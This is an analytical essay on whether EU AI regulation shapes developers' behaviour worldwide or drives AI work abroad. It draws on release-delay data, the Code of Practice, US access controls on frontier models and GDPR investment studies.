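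Europe's market is large enough to matter to frontier developers. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* lists EU member states among the company's top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. OpenAI has reason to say this when courting a regulator, but its behaviour also suggests that Europe matters to it. In August 2026 it brought advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets, its largest expansion of the service, after adding eight markets in the previous six months. A single country has less influence. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, argues that developers might leave the UK rather than meet a requirement they do not already meet, so a Brussels effect is more likely than a London one.

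Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's capacity to regulate as high. They expected well-made rules to be easier to enforce and follow, and thought customers outside the EU might treat compliance with them as a sign of a trustworthy product. The EU's record since then is less impressive. The standards for high-risk systems are late, and by early December 2026 the AI Office had not decided whether to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic.

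Strictness matters because a European rule can change what developers do elsewhere only if it requires more than the rules there. The AI Act's duties on copyright and training data go beyond California's SB 53, but both laws make large developers write down how they manage catastrophic risk. The largest developers had also begun to do this voluntarily. That part of the Act therefore adds fairly little to what companies would do anyway.

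Bradford's condition that targets cannot escape requires the regulated activity to stay where the regulator can reach it. An investor can move money from Frankfurt to Singapore in a day, but a developer cannot move its European customers, and the AI Act applies to whoever sells to them. The condition therefore holds for products but fails for a model that a developer uses only inside an American data centre, and the Act may not cover such a model.

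Siegmann and Anderljung use "inelastic" differently, to describe customers who keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. If too many customers would stop buying, the European market shrinks and companies become more willing to leave it. Whether customers would keep buying frontier models probably depends on who else has to comply. A European business can easily switch from one developer's model to another's, but it can't avoid the cost of compliance by switching if every developer selling in Europe bears the same cost.

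The hardest condition to judge is whether a company can cheaply make two versions, because the answer differs from one duty to the next. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for cases where a developer has to change something fundamental at an early stage and then maintain two versions in parallel. For a frontier model, that would mean a second training run, which hardly any company would pay for just to serve one region. If a developer leaves out of its training data the websites whose owners have reserved their rights under European copyright law, the resulting model lacks that text for users everywhere. A developer likewise tests a model for dangerous capabilities once, and the results are as useful in America as in Europe.

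Other duties are easy to confine to Europe. A company can send its incident reports only to the AI Office, filter a chatbot's answers differently in each country, or switch off a feature for anyone with a European billing address. It can switch off the whole model in Europe just as easily. Because a second training run is expensive, a developer who stays in Europe is more likely to comply everywhere, and the only cheap alternative is to withhold the model from Europe.

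### What forecasters expected

Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the AI Act were likely to have a de facto effect outside the EU. They estimated that the rules for high-risk systems would cover 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. Within that share, they expected companies to comply worldwide for medical devices, some software for managing workers, and certain legal technology. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Requirements for risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were among those they considered more likely to spread. They thought developers of foundation models might also comply, which would mean that products built on those models met EU requirements by default.

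In the Brookings analysis, Engler expected a more limited effect. Manufacturers of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices would tend to build everything to the European standard, because a second production line for a second set of rules is expensive. But they would also help to write that standard through international bodies, so the EU would not be setting it alone. Software is more flexible, though some of it is hard to split. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users, and its owner would find it hard to run them by different rules in different places. But a company that builds a separate hiring model for each client could easily follow the Act for its European clients and skip the expensive parts, such as human oversight, for the rest. Engler did expect website chatbots to tell users everywhere that they are machines, because the notice costs almost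 nothing.

In 2024, Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued that the AI Act follows the model of product safety law, which is better suited to regulating household appliances than to protecting fundamental rights. They warned that if this model spread around the world, the EU might export the weaker part of its own approach. They called this a "Brussels side-effect".

Most of these forecasts are still untested. The rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, so no company has yet had to decide whether to follow them outside Europe. The duties on general-purpose models do apply, but Engler's forecasts and those of Siegmann and Anderljung were made before legislators had settled them. By Engler's reasoning, a frontier model should resemble LinkedIn, since one model serves everybody. The app people use to reach it is more like the hiring software.

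### A developer's choice

Suppose a developer earns a profit of €2.0 billion a year in Europe before the cost of a new rule. Following the rule worldwide would cost €0.3 billion a year, while making and maintaining a separate European version would cost €0.6 billion, including compliance. If the developer leaves Europe, it earns nothing there and pays nothing. The table gives its annual gain compared with leaving, in billions of euros.

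| Situation | Comply everywhere | Separate European version | Leave Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| European profit of 2.0 | **1.7** | 1.4 | 0 |
| European profit of 2.0, and the rule costs 0.5 in lost sales elsewhere | 1.2 | **1.4** | 0 |
| European profit of only 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | **0** |

A developer applies European rules worldwide when one version is cheaper than two. It splits its product when customers outside Europe dislike the changes the rules require, perhaps because the model refuses more requests, and the lost sales make a separate version worthwhile. It stays away when European sales would bring in too little to pay for either approach.

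A developer picks the cheapest of three options. Complying everywhere costs the compliance work plus any sales lost outside Europe, splitting means paying for a second version, and leaving means giving up the European profit. With the figures above, the developer switches from complying everywhere to splitting once lost sales outside Europe exceed €0.3 billion.

The relevant profit is what the product in question earns in Europe. A developer that earns €2.0 billion there would be foolish to leave, but it may well withhold a single feature that would bring in only €0.2 billion. The feature belongs in the third row of the table, although the company as a whole belongs in the first. This is one reason to expect companies to withhold features much more often than they leave the market.

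Delaying a launch costs even less. If the feature would earn €0.2 billion a year, launching three months late costs about €0.05 billion. A company gains by waiting if it expects to save more than that, for instance because a regulator is about to clarify a rule. Most customers will keep paying for last year's product in the meantime.

A company might also sell in Europe and ignore the rule. If its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €0.6 billion. Complying costs €0.3 billion, so on fines alone, ignoring the rule is cheaper if the chance of the maximum fine in a given year is below one half. But the Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market, which puts the whole €2.0 billion at risk. The Commission could not fine companies or restrict their models until August 2026, so companies that followed the model duties in the first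 year either expected later enforcement or had other motives.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most of the leading American developers signed the Code of Practice. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties.

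None of the developers left Europe over the Code, including Meta, which refused to sign it. Refusing is a much smaller step than leaving, because a company can comply with the statute without signing the Code. The signatures are fairly good evidence that most frontier developers thought the European market was worth the burden of the Code, but weak evidence of a Brussels effect, since a signatory promises nothing about how it will treat customers in India or Brazil.

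Better evidence would be a change in how a company handles its models everywhere. The natural place to look is developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond. The Code's signatories must have such a framework, and each company generally writes one for all its models rather than a separate European edition. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, long before the Code, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish theirs. The Code's drafters could build on what these companies were already doing. CSIS describes the process as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which seems right and makes it very hard to say who influenced whom.

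Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also required large developers to publish a safety framework, so if a company revises its framework this year, the reason may be California's law as much as the EU's Code. A convincing example of European influence would be a practice that the Code requires, that no developer followed before, that no other law demands, and that a developer now applies outside Europe. There is little public evidence of any such practice in safety frameworks.

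The public summary of training data comes closer, because it is a specifically European duty and anyone in the world can read the summary online. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, counted the summaries that providers had published in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its researchers had expected to find them with a simple search but needed a lot of manual work. They found some of the pages, including those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral, more or less by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary in a general help page about the AI Act. A missing summary is not always a breach, since older models have until August 2027 to comply. Still, companies that publish summaries where even specialists struggle to find them are probably doing the minimum that European law requires, and users elsewhere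 have so far gained very little.

### How often developers delayed models

The most complete evidence on withholding models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Anderljung was head of policy in 2022. Its researchers compared when 375 large language models released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 became available in the United States, the EU and the UK. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

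The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26) relative to the United States. Together these roughly match the 68 cases whose causes the researchers examined, so a model delayed or withheld in both places presumably counts twice. The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

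The main regulation involved was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text-only models. Meta had the highest rate of any company, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI does not attribute this to a single cause, but Meta's plans to train on Facebook and Instagram posts made it unusually exposed to data protection law.

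The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection statutes, so the text of the law alone doesn't explain why their rates differed. GovAI thinks the difference is likely due to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the rules apply to language models. A regulator could therefore reduce delays without a new statute by giving clear answers sooner. Market size helps determine whether a company will pay for compliance, but companies did not neglect the smaller UK market first, because complying there was less demanding.

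GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused developers to delay or withhold releases. Its data cover eight years ending in May 2026, and the Act's duties for models applied only in the last ten months. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August, so developers that ignored them in those months faced no fine. The study is good evidence that the prospect of the AI Act did not frighten developers away, but it doesn't show how they behave now that the Commission can punish them.

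Press reports of the study emphasized different laws. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, led with the contrast between the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Euronews (2026) named the AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite for delays, along with data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act. Both can be accurate, because a company may cite a law that was not the main obstacle. It may prefer to blame EU law rather than admit that its product was unfinished or that it lacked chips. GovAI's researchers relied on public sources and call their attribution to regulation tentative, so this bias may have inflated their count of 56 in 68 cases caused by regulation.

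The headline rate also gives late minor updates, which hardly matter, the same weight as other late releases. The researchers separately checked how often Europeans had to wait for the world's best model, as ranked by the Epoch Capabilities Index. This never happened in the UK and happened once in the EU, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the web app 71 days late. But European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as American ones. Anthropic had one model for both continents and split only the product, as one would expect from the reasoning about training costs.

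Delays have generally become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe. GovAI suggests this is because the companies have grown from research organisations into businesses with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because the data protection rules have become clearer. Europeans missed some models in those months, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, but these went only to selected organisations, so most Americans did not get them either.

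### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

GovAI counted language models, so its figures leave out many of the AI features that companies build into other products. Apple's dispute with the Commission over such features is the best-known case. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", may favour their own services or combine personal data across those services, and requires them to let competitors' products work with theirs. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to EU users that year. It argued that opening the features to competitors could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the features would harm competition.

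Apple Intelligence came to European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch. iPhone Mirroring, a feature that shows the phone's screen on a Mac, did not arrive with it. Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe, and the features were free, so it probably lost few sales by delaying them. Apple could therefore use the delay to put pressure on the Commission, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it was caution and how much was bargaining.

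Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated something like this in 2022, when they wrote that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act might affect how big technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. They also expected much of the two laws to have no strong effect elsewhere, because companies could afford to treat Europeans differently. Critics who blame "EU regulation" for an AI product missing from Europe may therefore be right that an EU law is the cause, but wrong if they assume it is the AI Act.

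### American controls on European access

In June 2026 Europeans lost access to one of the world's best models because of an order from the US government, not a European one. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company complied, but disagreed that such a narrow weakness justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

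The order targeted foreign nationals, but Americans lost access to the models too. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably keep foreign nationals out, so it shut down access for everyone. Bradford's reasoning about products that companies cannot divide applies here, though to an American rule instead of a European one. A company can sort its users by country fairly easily, but it usually doesn't know their nationality. If the order had instead applied to everyone outside the United States, Anthropic could probably have kept its American service running.

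Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations:

- On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.
- On the same day OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for about 20 companies, each approved by the government, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes. The preview was for the United States only.
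- On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers got it back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).
- OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports.

These interruptions were shorter than many of the delays people blame on European law, but they came without warning and affected the most capable models, which European law had rarely kept from Europeans. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Siegmann and Anderljung had considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. The United States passed no such law, but its government used export controls it already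 had, which took effect the same evening.

European officials also had uneven access to the restricted models. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5 but could test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. ENISA's access to Mythos did not include the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Both companies face the same European law, so that law cannot explain the difference. Anthropic's stricter policy on Mythos may explain part of it, since the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. The American controls, which began the same month Anthropic agreed to give ENISA access, may explain some of the rest.

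### Since enforcement began

The clearest European delays since 2 August 2026 have affected agents, not the models they run on. OpenAI launched its personal agents, dots, on 29 September. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK could not use them, and that OpenAI gave no date. They became available there on 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta's agent, Muse, took longer. It came out in the United States on 8 September, according to StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026), and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its European launch on 7 December.

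| What Europeans waited for | Wait after the US launch | What they could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus in the web app (2024) | 71 days | The same model through the programming interface |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones (2024–25) | About 5 months | The same iPhones without these features |
| Dots on OpenAI's Pro plan (2026) | 64 days | Dots on a Business Premium plan |
| Muse (2026) | 90 days | Meta's existing AI assistant |

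The AI Act is unlikely to be the main cause, judging by who had access to dots. Business Premium customers in Europe had dots from the start, although the Act's duties on a general-purpose model are the same whether the customer is a business or a private person. Subscribers in the UK and Switzerland also had to wait, and the Act does not apply in either country. This second point is weaker because OpenAI may simply treat western Europe as one region. Data protection law is a more plausible obstacle for a product that reads people's email and signs in to websites for them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started with the Pro plan because dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited launch would help it learn how people use them. That explains why OpenAI began with few users but not why it left out Europeans who paid for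 the same plan.

Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement has had no effect on releases. The Commission has not yet fined a developer over the model duties. A large first fine could change what other developers expect to pay, and might persuade a company like Meta to comply more fully or hold back its next model. The UK will be a useful comparison if developers start withholding models because of the AI Act, since its data protection law is much like the EU's but it has no equivalent of the Act. The release of a flagship model in the UK but not the EU would be the first strong sign that the Act was keeping models out.

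## Does AI development move elsewhere when Europe regulates alone?

Most frontier developers already sell to Europeans from abroad, so where they do their work is a separate question from whether they keep selling in Europe. At least four things could move independently: training runs, company headquarters, investment and researchers. A developer could keep its head office in Paris, train its models in Texas, raise money in California and hire half its researchers in London.

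Moving AI development out of Europe counts as leakage only if the European rule no longer applies to it. If a French company moves to California but still has to follow the European rule, France loses jobs and tax revenue, while the people the rule protects are as safe as before.

### Rules about places and rules about markets

Some rules apply to work done in a particular place, and a company can escape them by doing the work elsewhere. A developer who dislikes French planning law, for example, can build the data centre in Norway. Other rules apply to anyone who sells in a particular market, wherever their servers or head office are, and a company can escape these only by giving up its customers there.

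The AI Act is mainly a market rule. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the Act covers any company that places an AI system on the EU market. If a French developer of general-purpose models moved to California but kept its European customers, it would have the same duties and would also have to appoint a representative in the EU.

| EU rule | What triggers it | Does moving the work abroad avoid it? |
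|---|---|---|
| AI Act: duties on providers of models and high-risk systems | Supplying the EU market | No |
| AI Act: a company's own use of its AI system | Use in the EU | Probably, if the output also stays outside |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A business establishment in the EU, or serving or monitoring people there | Only for data about people elsewhere |
| Copyright law | Copying in the EU | Yes, but a duty under the AI Act remains |
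| Digital Markets Act | A large platform's users in the EU | No |
| Planning and grid rules for data centres | Building in the EU | Yes |

In copyright, rules that depend on where a model is trained can work together with rules that depend on where it is sold. A developer can avoid European copyright law by copying its training texts onto servers in Virginia. But the AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, and according to its recitals, this applies wherever the model was trained.

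The Act's weak point is internal deployment, since it may not cover a model that a company uses only outside the EU. A European developer therefore has some reason to do its most sensitive internal work abroad. Leakage of this work would be the most worrying kind, because internal use includes using AI to build better AI.

For everything else, the law gives foreign companies little reason to stay away and some reason to come. King & Spalding argue that the European system places a heavier burden on providers from outside the EU, because it was built around European participants, and advise them to consider a local presence. (The firm advises such companies, so it has a reason to stress their difficulties.)

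### How a market rule can still push companies out

The best argument that the AI Act shifts development abroad is that it reaches European start-ups at an earlier, weaker stage than American ones. Start-ups usually sell to nearby customers first, so a European start-up has to deal with the Act from its first sale, while an American one can ignore it until it is large enough to afford the lawyers.

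Compliance costs make this worse because they are largely fixed. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports figures that Lily Haak of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, cited in an opinion piece. In April 2026 the Commission put the additional cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for some high-risk systems already subject to product safety and quality rules. SQ Magazine, a technology publication, estimated about €29,300 a year for each AI system.

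Suppose a European start-up has one high-risk product and annual revenue of €500,000. If compliance costs €29,300, it takes almost 6% of that revenue. An American competitor that grows at home and enters Europe with revenue of €20 million pays about 0.15% of its revenue. An early-stage investor choosing between the two may prefer the American company, and a founder who expects this may start the company in the United States.

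Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness gave this view official support. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and listed the AI Act's compute threshold among the rules that hold companies back. He also reported that 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 had reached a value of $1 billion, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

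In mid-2025, more than thirty founders and investors also warned in an open letter that the Act could create a "fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment" and discourage investment, Vestbee reports. According to European Generation, start-ups have warned that companies will put their core research, model training and riskier experiments in more permissive places. That would be full leakage only if the resulting products were not sold in Europe.

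These statements show what founders fear, and founders also have an interest in lighter rules. Surveys of founders are weak evidence too. In one survey of 113 European start-ups, described by ActuIA, only 65% had known about the AI Act beforehand, so about a third were judging a law they had just heard of. A survey in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* asked about actual behaviour. One-third of developers at small European technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, and 60% had not. These changes do not show that companies moved elsewhere, and the main reasons for them, data handling and safety checks, suggest that data protection law accounts for part of the result.

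The cost estimates matter much more for a small recruitment-software company than for a frontier developer, for which €40,000 is trivial. They also exclude the separate duties on general-purpose models, which cost more but apply to companies that spend far more on training.

### Europe's share of frontier AI

Europe's share of frontier development is small on every common measure. The model and private investment figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, and the venture capital figures come from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

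| Measure, 2025 | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models | 2 | 50 | 30 |
| Private investment in AI | $20.9 billion | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Private investment in generative AI | $3.2 billion | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Venture capital for AI companies (Europe: EU only) | $15.8 billion | $194 billion | $13.9 billion |

One of Europe's two notable models was French and the other British, so the EU had just one. The count depends on where the authors' institutions are based, so it can miss Europeans who work for American companies, such as researchers at Google DeepMind in London. The investment figures understate China's total because they leave out most government money.

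Europe also has little of the world's computing power. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the performance of large AI computing clusters was in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal shares in Germany and France. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's current share of AI compute at roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. It projects that European capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but that Europe's share will still be only slightly above 5% because the rest of the world is also adding capacity.

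Europe also has fewer very large data centres, which matters because a frontier training run needs a lot of computing power in one place. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* reports that France is the only European country due to have any of the world's twenty largest.

Europe's share of AI investment can fall without any investment leaving. According to Stanford HAI, private AI investment rose by 7.2% in Europe in 2025 and by 160.2% in the United States. Given these growth rates, Europe's share of the world total must have fallen from about 13% to 6%, even though Europe received more money than the year before. Perhaps it would have received much more under lighter rules, but its share fell because of the American boom. Venture capital did not flow out of the EU on balance either. According to the OECD, European AI companies received $15.8 billion in 2025, while EU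 investors put $14.5 billion into AI companies worldwide.

The evidence on researchers also doesn't show an exodus to the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures cover arrivals from the whole world, and American immigration policy may explain much of the drop, so they don't prove that Europeans like the EU's rules.

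### Mistral

Mistral is the EU's strongest candidate for a frontier developer. It was founded in 2023, while legislators were negotiating the rules for general-purpose models. It lobbied against those rules but has kept its headquarters in Paris. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

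Samsung, a Korean company, led Mistral's €3bn funding round, and the American firms Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst also invested. The AI Act therefore did not keep foreign money out. But *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads. European governments want Mistral to succeed, and a start-up without that support might find it harder to attract investors. Mistral also sells independence from American suppliers, which gives it an unusually good reason to stay in Europe.

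Mistral's funding round was small by American standards. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than ten times as much. Mistral's example shows that a developer can grow under the AI Act, but it doesn't show that one can catch up with the leading companies.

### Capital, electricity and 27 markets

Europe was behind long before the AI Act. The unicorns in Draghi's count were founded between 2008 and 2021, and the Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3 the year before, and no European company had anything comparable. Older rules may have contributed to the gap, but the AI Act can at most have widened it.

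Money is probably the biggest part of the explanation. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They paid for much of it with profits from older businesses, and Europe has no technology companies of that size. European start-ups also find it hard to raise large sums once they outgrow their first investors. Draghi gave great weight to capital markets, so critics who cite his report only against regulation leave out much of his argument.

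Electricity is the main constraint on data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value. A country with slow permits and a long queue for grid connections can lose training runs even if it has no AI law. The rules on permits and grid connections apply to where a data centre is built, and Europe could speed up both processes without amending the AI Act.

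Europe's market of 450 million consumers is also not fully unified, because companies still have to deal with different languages, tax systems and national authorities. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish think tank Funcas, argues that Europe's core challenge is "not a lack of regulation, but a lack of scale". On this view, postponing the AI Act would do little to close the gap and would weaken the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter.

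The UK, which has no AI Act, offers a rough comparison. Its AI companies received $13.8 billion in venture capital in 2025, nearly as much as those of the entire EU, which has more than six times as many people. This is weak evidence that the AI Act drives investment away, because three deals made up about half of the British total and London was attracting a large share of Europe's venture capital well before the Act. The UK produced just one notable model in 2025, the same number as France, so being outside the AI Act has evidently not been enough to create a group of frontier developers.

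### Investment after the GDPR

The AI Act is too recent for good studies of its effect on frontier development, so the closest causal evidence comes from the GDPR. The EU adopted that law in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019 in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021).

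The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Europe with the change in the United States over the same period. If European deals stayed at 100 a month while American ones rose from 100 to 125, European deals would have fallen by 20% relative to American ones. The method attributes that relative fall to the law, on the assumption that the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend.

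After GDPR enforcement began, monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. It was largest in the first six months, though some of it lasted into the next six. The effects were much smaller between the law's adoption and its enforcement.

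A relative fall in European deals does not show where the deals went. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and ten move from Europe to the United States. Europe then has 90 and the United States 110, a relative fall of 18%, although only 10% of European deals moved. The relative fall would also be 18% if 18 European deals were not made anywhere and the United States still had 100. The three economists found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world outside the United States, so deals moving to America are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

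*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a newer paper by two of the same economists, adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not. A general European slump would affect both, so this design isolates the GDPR's effect better than the earlier one. In the data-dependent industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in relative terms. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or invest alone.

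Some American investors responded by working with European investors rather than leaving. In an earlier version of the study, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that investors relied more on joint deals, particularly with a lead investor from the EU, and that this partly offset the decline. A local partner presumably understands the rules better. Funcas adds that the American pullback eventually moderated, which suggests that investors adapted to the law.

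### App exits after the GDPR

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022). They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR made about a third of available apps disappear. In the following quarters, the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced consumers' long-run benefit from apps by about a third.

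A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused much of the decline. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to support newer versions of Android, and it was removing outdated apps, copies and apps without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps vanished on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar collapse, although its developers had to follow the same law. Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law alone had removed a third of the world's apps.

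This is a strong objection to the figure for exits. It is weaker against the figure for new apps, although Google's stricter review may have kept some of those out too. Neither figure measures leakage, because an app that disappears from the store has not moved to another country. Some of the losses may have been intended, since NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022) also describes the surviving apps as less intrusive.

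### How far the GDPR evidence carries over

The GDPR is a useful precedent because it too covers foreign companies that serve Europeans. European ventures still lost investment relative to American ones, which suggests that the rule did not affect everyone equally and supports the argument about the home market. The AI Act could well have the same effect on start-ups that build high-risk products.

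These results are much harder to apply to frontier developers. The GDPR's effects were largest for young companies that sold to consumers, while a frontier developer employs compliance staff and raises billions. Europe also had many data ventures to lose in 2018, but it has very few frontier developers today. A 26% fall in the number of deals would mean hundreds fewer small companies and might not affect any training run above 10^25 FLOP.

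The effects of a law may also not appear until it is enforced. Investors reacted to the GDPR mostly after enforcement began, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals, patents and venture funding for healthcare AI over six years. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement, except that one OECD dataset showed a difference between the averages for EU and non-EU countries. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of the announcement, but it is little guide to what will happen once medical device makers have to comply, which for most of them is in August 2028.

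### How much leakage would cancel the benefit?

Even if some activity leaves, a rule can still make the world safer. Suppose a rule cuts risk by 40% wherever it applies. Activity that leaves escapes the rule and becomes 20% riskier than before, perhaps because the new location has weaker oversight. If the total risk was 1 at the start and a share *L* of the activity leaves, the new total is

0.6 × (1 − *L*) + 1.2 × *L* = 0.6 + 0.6*L*.

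| Share of activity that leaves | Change in total risk |
|---|---|
| None | −40% |
| 20% | −28% |
| 50% | −10% |
| About 67% | 0 |
| All | +20% |

The rule would do more harm than good only if more than two-thirds of the activity left. Even if the 26.1% fall in European deals after the GDPR had been entirely due to relocation, and frontier AI activity left at the same rate, the rule would still reduce risk by about 24%.

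In general, the break-even share is the reduction in risk divided by the sum of that reduction and the extra risk from leaving. It therefore takes fewer departures to cancel the benefit of a weak rule. If a rule cuts risk by only 10% and departing activity becomes 20% riskier, as before, the benefit is gone once a third of the activity has left. The worst case is a rule that is expensive to follow but does little for safety, because it drives out more activity and has less benefit to offset the added risk.

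These percentages apply only to the activity that a rule covers, and for Europe the amount covered matters more than leakage. If risk is proportional to compute, a rule about work done in Europe, which has about 5% of the world's compute, could reduce world risk by at most 2%, or 1.4% if a fifth of the activity left. On the same assumption, a market rule that covered developers with 80% of the world's compute could reduce it by 32%. The 32% figure is too high in practice, because developers can apply some safeguards only in Europe and the AI Act may not reach models they never sell. But Europe clearly gains far more from regulating sellers than from regulating local work.

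Environmental economists have studied a similar problem for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental law drives polluting factories to countries with laxer rules. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the evidence and finds some harmful short-run effects on trade, jobs and plant location, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences on where companies produce. AI training may be more mobile than steelmaking, since a developer can rent computing power abroad and send its data there in hours.

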